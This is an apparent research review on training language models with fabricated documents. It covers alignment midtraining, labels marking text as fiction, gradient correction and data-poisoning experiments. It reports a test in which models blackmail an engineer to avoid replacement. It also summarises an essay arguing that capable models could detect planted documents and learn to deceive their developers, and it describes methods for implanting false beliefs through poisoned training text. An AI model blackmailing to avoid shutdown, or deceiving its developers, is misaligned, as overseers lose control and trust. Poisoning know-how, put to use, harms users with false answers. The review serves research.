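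OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger trial of the same documents. In March 2026, the company's researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another copy on the same amount of the misaligned ones. They then trained both copies, and a third that had been trained on neither set, to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either set usually behaved at least as well as the third copy, and on one test the misaligned documents helped more. When the models worked as agents, the average differences disappeared. The researchers suspect that training on documents about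 alignment made the topic more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaved.

If that is right, the subject of the documents mattered more than their endings. Writing histories in which AI went well would then be a less promising way to improve AI, and histories in which it went badly might be somewhat less harmful than they seem.

Anthropic's results are more favourable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on openly fictional stories about admirable AI. In a simulated office where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate run, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which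 trains a model with rewards. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct mathematics and code. The documents differed too, since Anthropic's stories described a character's reasons at length. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training contradicts the fabricated documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. One corpus described clerks who followed a charter based on fairness, which never mentions cost. The team trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of this corpus, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice was no longer the cheapest, the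 model still followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the last training step with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the clerk took the cheapest crew against the charter. This version of the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation, since both knew the charter and endorsed it over profit at similar rates. The documents determined what the model said about its motives, while a handful of later examples determined how it acted. The experiments on Mars-like facts could not separate these two effects. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, but the contrast is large. Kutasov and colleagues noticed a smaller gap of this kind in Claude, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

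### Whether a model could see through the documents

So far, the models in these experiments have shown no signs of knowing that someone wrote their documents to influence them. The forum essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that more capable models might work this out, because language models are very good at inferring who wrote a text and nothing else in the corpus refers to the invented articles and stories. Such a model could conclude that its developers had tried to control its picture of the world because they didn't trust it. It might then adopt a familiar role from fiction, the child who discovers that its parents have lied and turns against them, and learn to deceive. The essay favors honest training text and gives Claude's constitution as an example, because it is meant to shape the model's principles without changing its beliefs about the world.

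The author calls the argument speculative, and commenters question several of its steps. One commenter sees no evidence for the resentment and thinks it is less likely in a model that began with a good character than in one that was corrected later. The same commenter points out that developers don't have to lie. They could tell the model that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose, and the commenter doubts that this would weaken the effect.

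Another reply is that a model in pretraining has no settled view of itself and no reason to think about its developers. To feel deceived afterwards, it would have to remember the documents in detail and then single them out from all the other synthetic text it had read. Pretraining corpora already contain so much synthetic text that this last step is a real difficulty for the argument. The author answers that invented news makes claims about the world, unlike worked mathematics, and that a model could care about the difference.

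The two sides also disagree about the earlier experiments on sources. The essay relies on Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose model learned less from definitions tagged as unreliable. The first commenter replies that Slocum and colleagues found the credibility of a document's source made almost no difference. The essay's author responds that both experiments were tiny compared with the 11 billion tokens Tice and colleagues generated, and that implanted claims can be detected in a model's activations when they contradict basic knowledge.

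That mark is weakest where retrospectives would need it, since the probes missed every claim about events after the training cutoff. A history of the 2030s in which AI went well would also be hard to refute from the training data. But a history of 2025 in which no AI system misbehaved would conflict with much real reporting, and a model could learn to distrust the history's source, as in the tag experiment.

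The personhood experiment offers a small piece of evidence about present models. When the auditor insisted that the consortium didn't exist, Qwen3-32B agreed that it was invented, but apologised for making up the details itself and did not suggest that its training text was false. A more capable model might have concluded that the text was false. Telling models openly that a document is invented would remove the deception on which the essay's argument depends.

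### Calibration when the document affects the outcome

What a model reads in training can affect whether a claim about its own conduct proves true, though not whether a claim about Mars does. Consider the claim that a model will choose the aligned action on a given article question. In Tice and colleagues' results, this is true 55% of the time for a model trained on ordinary web text and 91% of the time for one trained with aligned documents throughout.

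Three people could make different forecasts of how often the second model will choose well. A sceptic ignores the documents because they are fabricated and predicts 55%. A believer takes them literally and predicts 100%, because the AI in them always chooses well. An engineer who has measured the effect of such training predicts 91%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 55% | 0.21 |
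| Believer | 100% | 0.09 |
| Engineer | 91% | 0.08 |

The believer does almost as well as the engineer, and far better than the sceptic, who applied the rule that an invented document is no evidence. The rule still holds in that none of the events in the documents happened, but the sceptic overlooked that the documents help cause the outcome they describe. The believer was also lucky in what the documents described. If they had all depicted misaligned AI, someone who took them literally would expect an aligned choice 0% of the time, the model would make one 49% of the time, and the Brier score would be 0.49.

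The same distinction explains why a predictable rise in confidence can be legitimate. Suppose a developer is 55% confident that a model will choose well, and knows that training it on certain documents will raise that confidence to 91%. This doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because that rule applies to learning about a fixed fact, and the training changes how the model will choose.

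A developer might then want documents that come true exactly. Suppose that the documents report good conduct in a share x of cases, and that training on them produces good conduct in a share g(x). The documents are accurate when

g(x) = x

On the rough figures above, a model trained on documents that always show AI behaving badly behaves well about 50% of the time, and one trained on documents that always show AI behaving well does so about 90% of the time. If the effect is linear in between, which nobody has tested, then a corpus in which AI behaves well in a fraction x of cases would produce a model that behaves well in a fraction g(x) = 0.5 + 0.4x. The two fractions are equal at x = 0.83, so a corpus in which AI behaves well about five times in six would accurately describe the model it produces. A corpus in which AI always behaves well would produce a better model but would overstate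 how often that model behaves well.

If training had a stronger effect, documents about wholly trustworthy AI could produce a wholly trustworthy model, and documents about wholly treacherous AI could produce a wholly treacherous one. Either corpus would come true, and a model that believed its own corpus would have a perfect Brier score of 0, so developers couldn't use calibration to decide which outcome to bring about.

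Few claims about AI concern only the model being trained on them. "AI systems turned out to be trustworthy" also covers other companies' systems, which the training doesn't change. If half of those systems are trustworthy and the documents raise the model's credence in each from 50% to 90%, its Brier score on them worsens from 0.25 to 0.41. In practice, such a model may behave well itself and still approve bad code from another company's agent.

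Even the model's forecast of its own conduct can go out of date. The two versions that Baines and colleagues trained on the charter endorsed it about equally, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. Later training had changed how often the model followed the charter without changing its stated endorsement. If both versions gave a 90% probability of following it, the first would be perfectly calibrated, and the second would have a calibration error of (0.90 − 0.13)², or 0.59.

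Moral personhood is harder still, because training can change the evidence without changing whether the model is a moral person. The imaginary consortium based its verdict partly on self-directed goals, and after training on documents about that verdict, Qwen3-32B generated statements that it had such goals. A real assessor in 2027 who relied on similar statements would be relying on claims that came from the documents. The assessor could become more confident that the model was a moral person, and so could a model trained on the assessor's report, even though only the first model's statements had changed.

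## Documents labelled as fiction or as false

A developer who wants to train on the 2041 Mars entry without deceiving the model could put a notice at the top, such as "This is an imagined future." That would be enough for a careful reader to discount the ending. If such notices had the same effect on models during training, labelled fabricated retrospectives would do little harm.

In the experiments so far, models mostly haven't.

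### Notices at the top of a document

Slocum and colleagues added notices to every synthetic document in some of their training sets. The simplest notice said that someone had put the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false account and identified the untrue parts. A third labelled the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

The notices weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the one about honeybees flying at 80 mph. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, which most resemble contested questions.

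When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the documents were false. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated the synthetic documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with warnings, yet it still adopted their claims when trained on them. After training, models rated documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had, and in some cases, such as the Kansas vote, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A developer therefore can't rely on a trained model to identify the fabricated documents.

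*Shared Imagination* (2024) reports a similar gap in models that had no extra training. The models read paragraphs about invented concepts. When asked directly, they could often tell that a concept wasn't real, but they were much less likely to choose "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist" when it was one of five answers to a question about the paragraph. The gap may be partly due to ordinary test-taking, since an exam question about a passage normally has an answer in the passage. But it suggests that a model can recognise that a concept is invented and still not use that knowledge.

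### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues did block belief completely when they replaced the documents with conversations between a user and an assistant. Each conversation began with a system prompt that gave the false account, labelled it as false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When later asked about the claims without that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers.

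This depended on both the conversation format and the instruction to pretend. In conversations with only a notice of falsehood, belief again fell only for egregious claims. Putting the instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered the scores on one of the harder tests, but it did not prevent belief in the more plausible claims.

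Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction gives the model a role to play, so that training changes the role and leaves the model's usual truthful character alone. A second mechanism may contribute. Next-token training pushes hardest on words the model doesn't expect. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to

1 − p

Suppose a model would normally give "450°F" a probability of 5% in a sentence about baking cakes. The push is 0.95. If the system prompt has told the model to claim 450°F, the probability might be 90% and the push only 0.10, so training changes the weights much less. This can't be the full explanation, because the longer notice also summarised the false account and still didn't stop the model from believing the plausible claims.

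A retrospective written as an encyclopedia entry uses the format that offered the least protection against a model believing the content. A developer who needs the material for another purpose might do better to turn it into conversations that begin "Pretend that it is 2041", although Slocum and colleagues tested this only with claims they knew to be false.

### How often labelled training text works

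*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) compared labelled and unlabelled documents on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Another described an invented dentist in Portland. Two further sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented things, each from a different field, with only a paragraph and five paraphrases for each novelist or thing. The labelled versions had strongly worded passages before and after the text stating that none of it was real.

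Penman counted the share of answers that treated the invented content as false:

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Labelled documents | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, fiction frame | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, named-source frame | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | not run | not run |

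The labelled documents average about 9% and the unlabelled ones 15%. The labels probably didn't make matters worse, since the unlabelled dentist result has a margin of 20 points either way, but we see no sign that they helped. In the two longer runs, the models' answers started out fairly neutral and moved towards belief as the models trained on more documents, labelled or not.

This may not conflict with the finding that notices help with egregious claims, although it seems to. A pop star winning an Olympic sprint is absurd, but the claim contradicts sports news rather than basic knowledge about the world, so it arguably belongs with the false Kansas result. The dentist, the novelists, the mixed set and the Mars entry are closer to claims about events after the knowledge cutoff.

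The strict scoring probably lowers the figures for labelled documents. An answer counted as accepting the claim if it added details that fitted the story, such as opening hours for the dentist. By that standard, someone who answers "Gryffindor" when asked which house Harry Potter joined has accepted that Harry Potter is real. A model might have learned that a text was fiction and still give answers that fit the story. Such answers would still mislead a user who wanted a dentist, or one who asked how many laboratories found the Martian microbes and was told "three".

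### Editing what the model learns from a document

The Goggles rows in the table come from Penman's remedy, which leaves the documents unlabelled and changes the training step instead. Goggles is a set of small networks that add a correction to each document's gradient (the weight changes that would improve the model's predictions) before the weights change:

weight change follows: document's gradient + Goggles correction

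The correction is meant to make the model learn the document's content as fiction. Penman prepared the networks as follows:

1. Language models wrote about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects, with about ten questions on each subject. Some documents made false claims about real things, and others described things that don't exist. Penman added four larger sets of existing documents.
2. The original Qwen3-8B answered the questions with the source text in its prompt and a statement that the text was fictional. In one of these answers, it called "Crysolene-7" a fictional polymer that does not exist, then gave the properties the text had invented for it.
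3. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, with a small set of added weights, trained on the documents without any label while Goggles corrected each gradient.
4. Penman compared this copy's answers with those from step 2 and adjusted Goggles to reduce the difference. The copy didn't have the source text or the statement in its prompt, so it could match the answers only through what it had learned in training.
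5. After 700 rounds of adjustment, Penman froze Goggles and used it on documents it had never processed.

The adjustment also had to leave the model's other answers alone. Penman therefore minimised the sum of two differences:

loss = difference on questions about the documents + difference on unrelated questions

On unrelated questions, such as trivia, the target was the original model's own answer.

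Penman reports that models trained through Goggles identified the content as fictional about 91% of the time, which appears to be an average over two versions. One version teaches the model to treat the content simply as fiction, and it averages 88% across the four sets. The other teaches the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planted the text to test whether models absorb false claims, and it averages 95%. Models trained with the second version mentioned this origin mainly when asked whether something was real, and never in answer to neutral questions.

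Performance elsewhere showed little sign of damage. Scores on tests of graduate-level science and common misconceptions stayed within the margin of error. Knowledge of real things connected with the invented subjects drifted by 0.7 points with the fiction frame, compared with 0.3 points after ordinary training. With the named-source frame it drifted by 3.3 points, all of it on questions about whether real things were real.

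The preparation took about 12 hours on 16 H100 processors, or 190 processor-hours, and a developer would have to repeat it for each model and each frame. Penman also tested a simpler method, in-context distillation, which trains the model on the documents and simultaneously on the answers of a copy that has been told the documents are fiction. It did at least as well as Goggles on the two sets where Penman tried it. It needs new questions and answers for every subject, and Penman estimates about 1,000 questions for the 74 novelists and other invented things. That is a modest amount of writing, so Goggles would be worthwhile mainly for a developer with very many subjects. For a corpus about life on Mars, distillation looks easier.

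Both methods require the developer to know which documents are fabricated, so neither helps with retrospectives that enter a corpus unnoticed. Penman tested Goggles only on an 8-billion-parameter model with small sets of added weights, and it is unclear whether it would work in pretraining. Goggles can fail if later training uses a lower learning rate than its preparation did, although the Sheeran and dentist runs succeeded at a tenth of the preparation rate. A version prepared only on short runs scored 32% on the Sheeran documents and left the model almost unable to answer the science questions. The Qwen model itself graded the answers for the novelist and mixed sets, while GPT-5.5, a stronger model, graded the other two.

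### How models know that Hogwarts is fictional

Novels rarely include a statement that their stories are invented, yet a language model trained on the *Harry Potter* books, or on the many web pages that retell them, can identify Hogwarts as fictional. Sutradhar and Roger include Hogwarts in their test of whether models can tell real things from fictional ones, an ability that training on documents about a single false claim can weaken. It is puzzling that a model can learn this distinction from text with hardly any labels, but can also come to believe the claims in thousands of labelled documents about Ed Sheeran.

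One explanation is that models learn that Hogwarts is fictional **from other texts**. Reviews, interviews with the author and encyclopedia articles discuss Hogwarts as an invention. A model has to represent Hogwarts as fictional to predict these texts well, but it can predict the rest of a labelled Sheeran document without using the label. In the experiments with notices, no other documents discussed the false accounts as false.

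The documents about Qwen3's supposed mistakes in *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* give this explanation some support, since the model mostly didn't adopt the mistakes unless its prompt identified it as Qwen3. These documents were partly about the claim being false, so the model had to keep track of its falsity to predict them. The comparison isn't exact, because unlike ordinary synthetic documents, these also never assumed that the claim was true. In one exception, a model trained on documents saying that Qwen3 believes the Great Wall of China is visible from space repeated this myth just as often when its prompt called it Claude.

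Well-known fiction also seems to disturb a model's other beliefs less than unfamiliar made-up claims do. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models with statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements came from popular fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob SquarePants's home. Others used made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The team put 100 statements of one kind in the prompt as if they were true, then asked whether a real fact was true, false or neither. They counted how often models stopped accepting facts they had accepted without those statements.

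The median model withdrew 27% of the true facts about cities after statements from fiction, and more than half after made-up statements. For definitions of words, the figures were 34% after fiction and 49% or 67% after made-up statements, depending on how the team constructed the names. Dies and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference. A model has presumably been trained on many mentions of Bikini Bottom and can distinguish it from real places, but it has no category for the made-up name Norminsk.

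These figures probably overstate how much the models' beliefs changed. After 100 lines about places that don't exist, a model may answer "neither" because the context suggests that the next question is also about an imaginary world. When the team instead trained truth probes that counted the invented statements as true, the probes reclassified less than 8% of the true facts as not true in every subject. The study also measured familiarity indirectly and did not train the language models. Still, it suggests that a fabricated retrospective is more like Norminsk than Hogwarts, because the laboratories of 2036 have no fan writing, criticism or film adaptations, and the first documents a model is trained on about them treat them as real.

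A developer could try to supply some of this missing culture by adding reviews of the 2041 encyclopedia, interviews with its writers and articles about the tradition of imaginary reference books. Each would treat the discovery as part of an invented work. If the explanation is right, these companion texts should be better than a notice on every entry at keeping the model from believing the discovery is real.

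Another possibility is that **models recognize fiction by its genre**. Novels have narrators, private thoughts and dialogue, and *Harry Potter* has magic. Synthetic documents usually imitate news reports, textbooks and encyclopedias, which models have learned to associate with facts. If so, every other feature of the text counts against a one-line notice that the document is fictional or false.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) show that models readily learn from fiction without such cues. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, avoiding science fiction and fantasy, and describe them in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained several base models on ordinary web text with these documents mixed in as 5% of the samples. The models got better at multiple-choice questions about the events. The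 test used only questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents.

The models learned least from plain outlines of the invented facts, even though they had memorised most of the outlines. There were far fewer outlines than documents, so each outline was repeated more often in training, and the effects of variety and repetition are hard to separate. The models also improved, though slightly less, on questions about invented events that the team had left out of training. Apparently they had learned something about what such documents tend to contain, as well as particular facts. A model trained on retrospectives might similarly become better at guessing what a retrospective would say about a dispute that none of its training documents covers.

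Kirchenbauer and colleagues didn't test whether the models treated the events as real. A model has to learn about Hogwarts to discuss it as fiction, so learning what happens in a story is not a failure in itself. The model fails if it learns the events without learning that someone made them up.

The evidence that genre determines whether a model believes a document's claims is weak. The original Llama model recognised many synthetic documents as synthetic and still learned from them, so recognising the kind of text doesn't seem to be enough to prevent belief. In an informal test posted on a forum, a researcher found that attributing a false story to a known fiction writer reduced belief much more than a flat denial did. A commenter pointed out that the test used only one claim, and the researcher later agreed that the result came largely from differences in wording and from the model learning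 to disbelieve that particular claim. Mentioning athletics or medals in the label made a large difference by itself. A better test would present the same set of false claims in novels and in encyclopedia entries, matched for length and for how directly they state each claim.

Penman raises a third possibility, that **labels are too short**. The plainest notice that Slocum and colleagues used is roughly 20 tokens long, or 4% of a 500-token document. The other 96% trains the model to predict text in which the claim is true. The notice is also the same every time, so the model soon learns to predict it almost perfectly. By the 1 − p rule, the notice then hardly changes the weights any further.

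Short labels may be part of the problem, but what the model has to do with the label probably matters more. The longer notice, which summarised the false account, did no better on plausible claims than the short one, and Penman's labels were already several sentences long and appeared at both ends of the document.

In these experiments, a model could ignore the label and still predict the training text almost as well. No later document asked who won the race and answered that Sheeran's victory was invented. Distillation and Goggles both reward the right answer to such questions, and the contradicting text in the earlier tag experiment also made the tag useful for prediction. A label on the Mars entry would therefore need to be accompanied by other training examples that show how the label should affect answers to questions about Mars.

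### Invented is different from false

Almost all the labels in these experiments marked a claim as false. This was accurate for Ed Sheeran's gold medal, but it would be inaccurate for a contested question. The three laboratories of 2036 are invented, but Mars may still have had life. If the model learned from a label to reject both, it would replace an unsupported belief that Mars once had life with an unsupported belief that it didn't.

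The harm to calibration could be just as large. Suppose a developer trains a model on retrospectives saying that ten contested claims proved true, and five of the claims later do. A model that stayed at 50% on every claim despite the documents would have a Brier score of 0.25. A model that believed the documents and gave every claim 95% would score 0.45, as would one that learned from the labels to give every claim 5%.

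Penman's method would need a change to avoid this. The original model writes the target answers from a prompt that pairs each false claim with the corresponding real fact, and a contested question has no such fact. But the method already has a second set of questions, on which the trained model must match the original model's answers. A developer could put "Did three laboratories find fossil microbes in 2036?" in the first set, with a target answer that calls the discovery invented, and "Did Mars ever have life?" in the second. If training succeeded on both, the model could describe the story, identify it as invented, and give the same probability of past life on Mars as it did before.

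## Mixing true and false accounts in continued pretraining

Instead of labelling the Mars entry, a developer could balance it with a second entry in which scientists rule out past life by 2036. Web text already contains rival accounts of most disputes, so a retrospective in a pretraining corpus would usually appear alongside conflicting accounts. The experiments on implanted claims mostly did not test such conflicts, because their synthetic documents all agreed. Other researchers have varied the proportions of true and false text, which helps show whether a model's credence depends on the amount of text on each side or on the evidence.

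### Raising the share of false text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired settled questions with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, or the cheetah and the tiger for the fastest animal. They wrote up both versions in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on text about 52 of these questions. Between runs they varied the poisoning ratio, the share of the text that gave the wrong answer.

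They classed a model's answer as correct, poisoned (the planted wrong answer) or ambiguous (anything else):

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. Churina and colleagues report in their abstract that over 55% of answers flipped at ratios of 50% to 100%, but their detailed results reach that level only at ratios of 90% and above.

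At the lower ratios of false to true text, the models' answers roughly matched the proportions in the text. With 10% false text, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% correct answers and 8% poisoned ones, so 11% of the answers that matched either account were poisoned. With 50% false text, the figure was about 43%. The models could already answer many of these questions correctly before the extra training, but that knowledge gave the true account only a small advantage.

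### Changing sides or becoming less sure

Churina and colleagues conclude that their models switched to the false account instead of becoming less sure, as a person who reads conflicting reports might. They base this on the finding that poisoned answers replaced correct ones while ambiguity hardly changed. A model that became less sure would hedge more as the amount of false text increased, which would give its users some warning.

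The ambiguous category is a poor measure of doubt, though. It includes malformed and off-topic replies, and a model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 51% may state it as plainly as one that gives it 99%. The team's measurements of logits are more informative. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and if the correct answer's logit leads by d, the odds in its favour are e^d to 1. By the end of training, the correct answer led by an average of 3 to 4 in the 3-billion-parameter model with 10% false text. It trailed by 1.5 with 50% false text and by 7.3 with only false text. On a single question, those deficits would give the wrong answer 82% and 99.9%, respectively, of the probability that the two answers share.

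So at high ratios the model was typically sure of the wrong answer. The result for the even mixture is harder to interpret because the leads varied widely between questions, with standard deviations of roughly 3 to 6. The average can be near zero even if the model is firmly right about some questions and firmly wrong about others.

The models could also defend their new answers. Early in training, one claimed that helium's atomic number is 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". The change was less complete in Russian, where the models gave more ambiguous answers to the same questions.

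Churina and colleagues report that the flips were abrupt and followed long stable periods. When all the text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or at most a million tokens. Some of this abruptness may come from the scoring. The team counted which answer was ahead, so a lead that fell steadily from 4 to −4 would appear as a single jump at zero. A developer who monitored only the model's answers would miss the earlier drift.

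In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) did find growing uncertainty. They continued the pretraining of four models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one detail, such as their university. They then measured entropy, or how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In bits, entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if two words have a 50% chance each. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell through most of the 48 layers, as it did in a copy trained without the conflicting biographies. In the last eight layers it rose towards 1, while the copy's kept falling towards 0.

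The two studies are compatible. Entropy is calculated for each prompt, so it can reveal uncertainty that a count of answers misses. The models also had not encountered the invented people in earlier training, whereas Churina and colleagues were overwriting familiar facts. A contested question falls between these cases, since a model has been trained on a lot of text about it but no agreed answer. Pham and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Marjanovic and colleagues that models are less certain about disputable facts than about settled ones.

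### Where the change happens and whether it can be undone

Churina and colleagues used a logit lens to see which answer the network would give if it stopped at each layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the change was concentrated in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. On the cheetah question, the poisoned model still favoured "cheetah" at layer 24, switched at about layer 28 and ended with "tiger" far ahead. The middle layers behaved differently from question to question and on average favoured neither answer, so the cheetah example doesn't show that the model generally reaches the correct answer first and overrides it in the late layers.

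To test whether the change was reversible, the team copied the activations at one layer of a clean model into the poisoned model at the last token of the prompt. This technique, called activation patching, restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in the late layers, which is partly expected because activations near the end of the network already contain most of the clean model's answer.

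Churina and colleagues also report that the strongest false beliefs were the hardest to reverse, but their statistics don't clearly support this. In the larger of the two models tested, the correlation between the correct answer's initial lead and the improvement from patching was −0.74. As they define the lead, a negative correlation means that patching moved the most strongly poisoned answers furthest, although those answers also had more room to improve.

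Pham and colleagues had less success. Patching one attention layer of GPT-2 XL with activations from a clean copy changed the answer in 21% of cases for invented people and 9% for real people and events. Targeting individual parts of the layer worked better. They found no general-purpose component for settling conflicts, so there may be no single place to intervene.

Patching is mainly a way to locate a belief. It requires a clean copy of the model, and a developer who has one can use that copy instead.

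### Frequency, consistency and style

An older explanation for how models choose between answers is that they prefer the one mentioned most. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often the subject of a fact and each possible answer appeared in the same training document. When asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered Google, which shared 5,167 documents with Bell Labs, instead of Nokia, which shared 1,744. In 38% of its errors, GPT-J preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. Larger models and finetuned ones had the same bias.

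This count measures how often words appear together, whether or not the text claims they are connected. An article denying that Google owns Bell Labs still adds to the count for "Google" and "Bell Labs". In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu distinguish these word statistics from facts and find that models are biased towards learning the statistics. A retrospective in which laboratories search for fossil microbes and find none also puts "Mars" next to "fossil microbes", so it might offset the original entry less than a developer would hope.

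Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of claim frequency more directly. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. The correct solution then received 44% to 49% of the combined probability of the two, falling short of 50% largely because the wrong solutions were shorter. In later tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the figure was 49% to 51%, so correct solutions had no advantage over equally common wrong ones that followed a consistent rule.

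When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the true one, the models usually preferred the false solution. They preferred it in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the text was false, and in 90% when 80% was false. These rates can exceed the share of false text even if the model's probabilities match that share, for the same reason that a credence of 60% can produce a belief rate of 100%.

Errors that followed no rule did worse. To measure this fairly, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of every error that could have appeared:

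correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

With random errors, the correct share was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters. The model preferred the correct solution in 87% of comparisons with only the one error in the training text, which suggests a much larger advantage. But a model that merely copied the training frequencies would also do well on that measure, because it would give half the probability to the correct solution and divide the other half among about a dozen errors.

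Retrospectives that all describe the same three laboratories in 2036 are like the consistent false rule. If each described a different invented discovery, perhaps none of the stories would become the model's answer to "Who found life on Mars?", but they would all still support "yes" if a user asked whether there had been life there.

A document's style also affects which account a model favors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on conflicting biographies of invented people, with five texts for each version. The model preferred details from newspaper-style texts to those from novel-style texts 64% of the time, and details from correctly spelled texts to those from badly spelled ones 60% of the time. It still preferred the newspaper-style details when the test sentences were written like a novel. Encyclopedia entries dated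 2041 might therefore outweigh an equal number of casual forum posts that say nobody knows.

Li and colleagues traced such preferences to agreement with other text. They gave conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added neutral texts that supported one group or both. The model favoured each group close to 50% of the time when both had equal support. When one group had more support, the model favoured it even on people whose biographies had no supporting text. They also erased the preference for newspaper style over novel style by supporting both equally, and reversed it by supporting the novels nine to one.

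In another version, the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000, and the model learned to use that too. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn to distrust documents dated after a certain year, provided that other text showed those documents to be wrong. The cue may need to come early, since Li and colleagues found no sign that the model's activations distinguished the two groups when the source's name came at the end of each biography.

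Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility when the documents are in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse this preference.

### Settling the question both ways

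Suppose a developer decides in advance to write 10,000 retrospectives in which Mars turns out to have had life and 10,000 in which it turns out not to have. The corpus would be the same whether or not Mars had life, so a careful reader who starts out 80% confident that it did would stay at 80%.

A model that follows the frequency of claims would instead move towards 50%. If n genuine documents give an answer and y of them answer "yes", adding r retrospectives, of which a share f end in "yes", gives:

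credence = (y + f × r) / (n + r)

If 800 of 1,000 genuine documents support "yes", the model's credence starts at 80%. Adding 1,000 retrospectives split evenly between "yes" and "no" lowers it to 65%, and adding 20,000 lowers it to about 51%. A balanced set of retrospectives therefore leaves the credence unchanged only if the existing documents are balanced too. The developer could keep the credence at 80% by making four in five retrospectives end in "yes", but would need to know the right proportion beforehand.

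This formula is a simplification because it gives every document equal weight and ignores style, wording and order. It also predicts only an average, and very different models can have the same average, just as they can have the same belief rate. On evenly balanced questions, one model might give "yes" a probability of 50% every time, while a badly overconfident one might give it 95% on half of them and 5% on the rest. The entropy Pham and colleagues measured suggests the first pattern for invented people, while the wide spread Churina and colleagues found between questions looks more like the second.

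Even a model that assigns each account a probability of exactly 50% could mislead users. Every retrospective presents the question as settled, so the model might tell one user that laboratories found fossils and another that they ruled life out. For the model to say that nobody knows, the training text would have to include enough documents that say so.

### False text in a full pretraining run

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence from pretraining in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They controlled 0.1% of those tokens, scattered at random through the data. They tested several attacks in separate runs, including one on beliefs that aimed to make the model favour one side in each of 100 comparisons.

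Half of the comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the team chose the favoured brand at random. The other half were factual, and the planted answer was always wrong, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. For each comparison, the team generated 50 questions, put 40 into the training text as conversations in which an assistant gave the planted answer, and kept 10 for testing. They then post-trained the models as usual on example answers and preferred answers.

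After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues show the increase only in charts whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so it was much smaller than the near-complete changes in belief that synthetic document finetuning can produce. In one conversation, the 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both.

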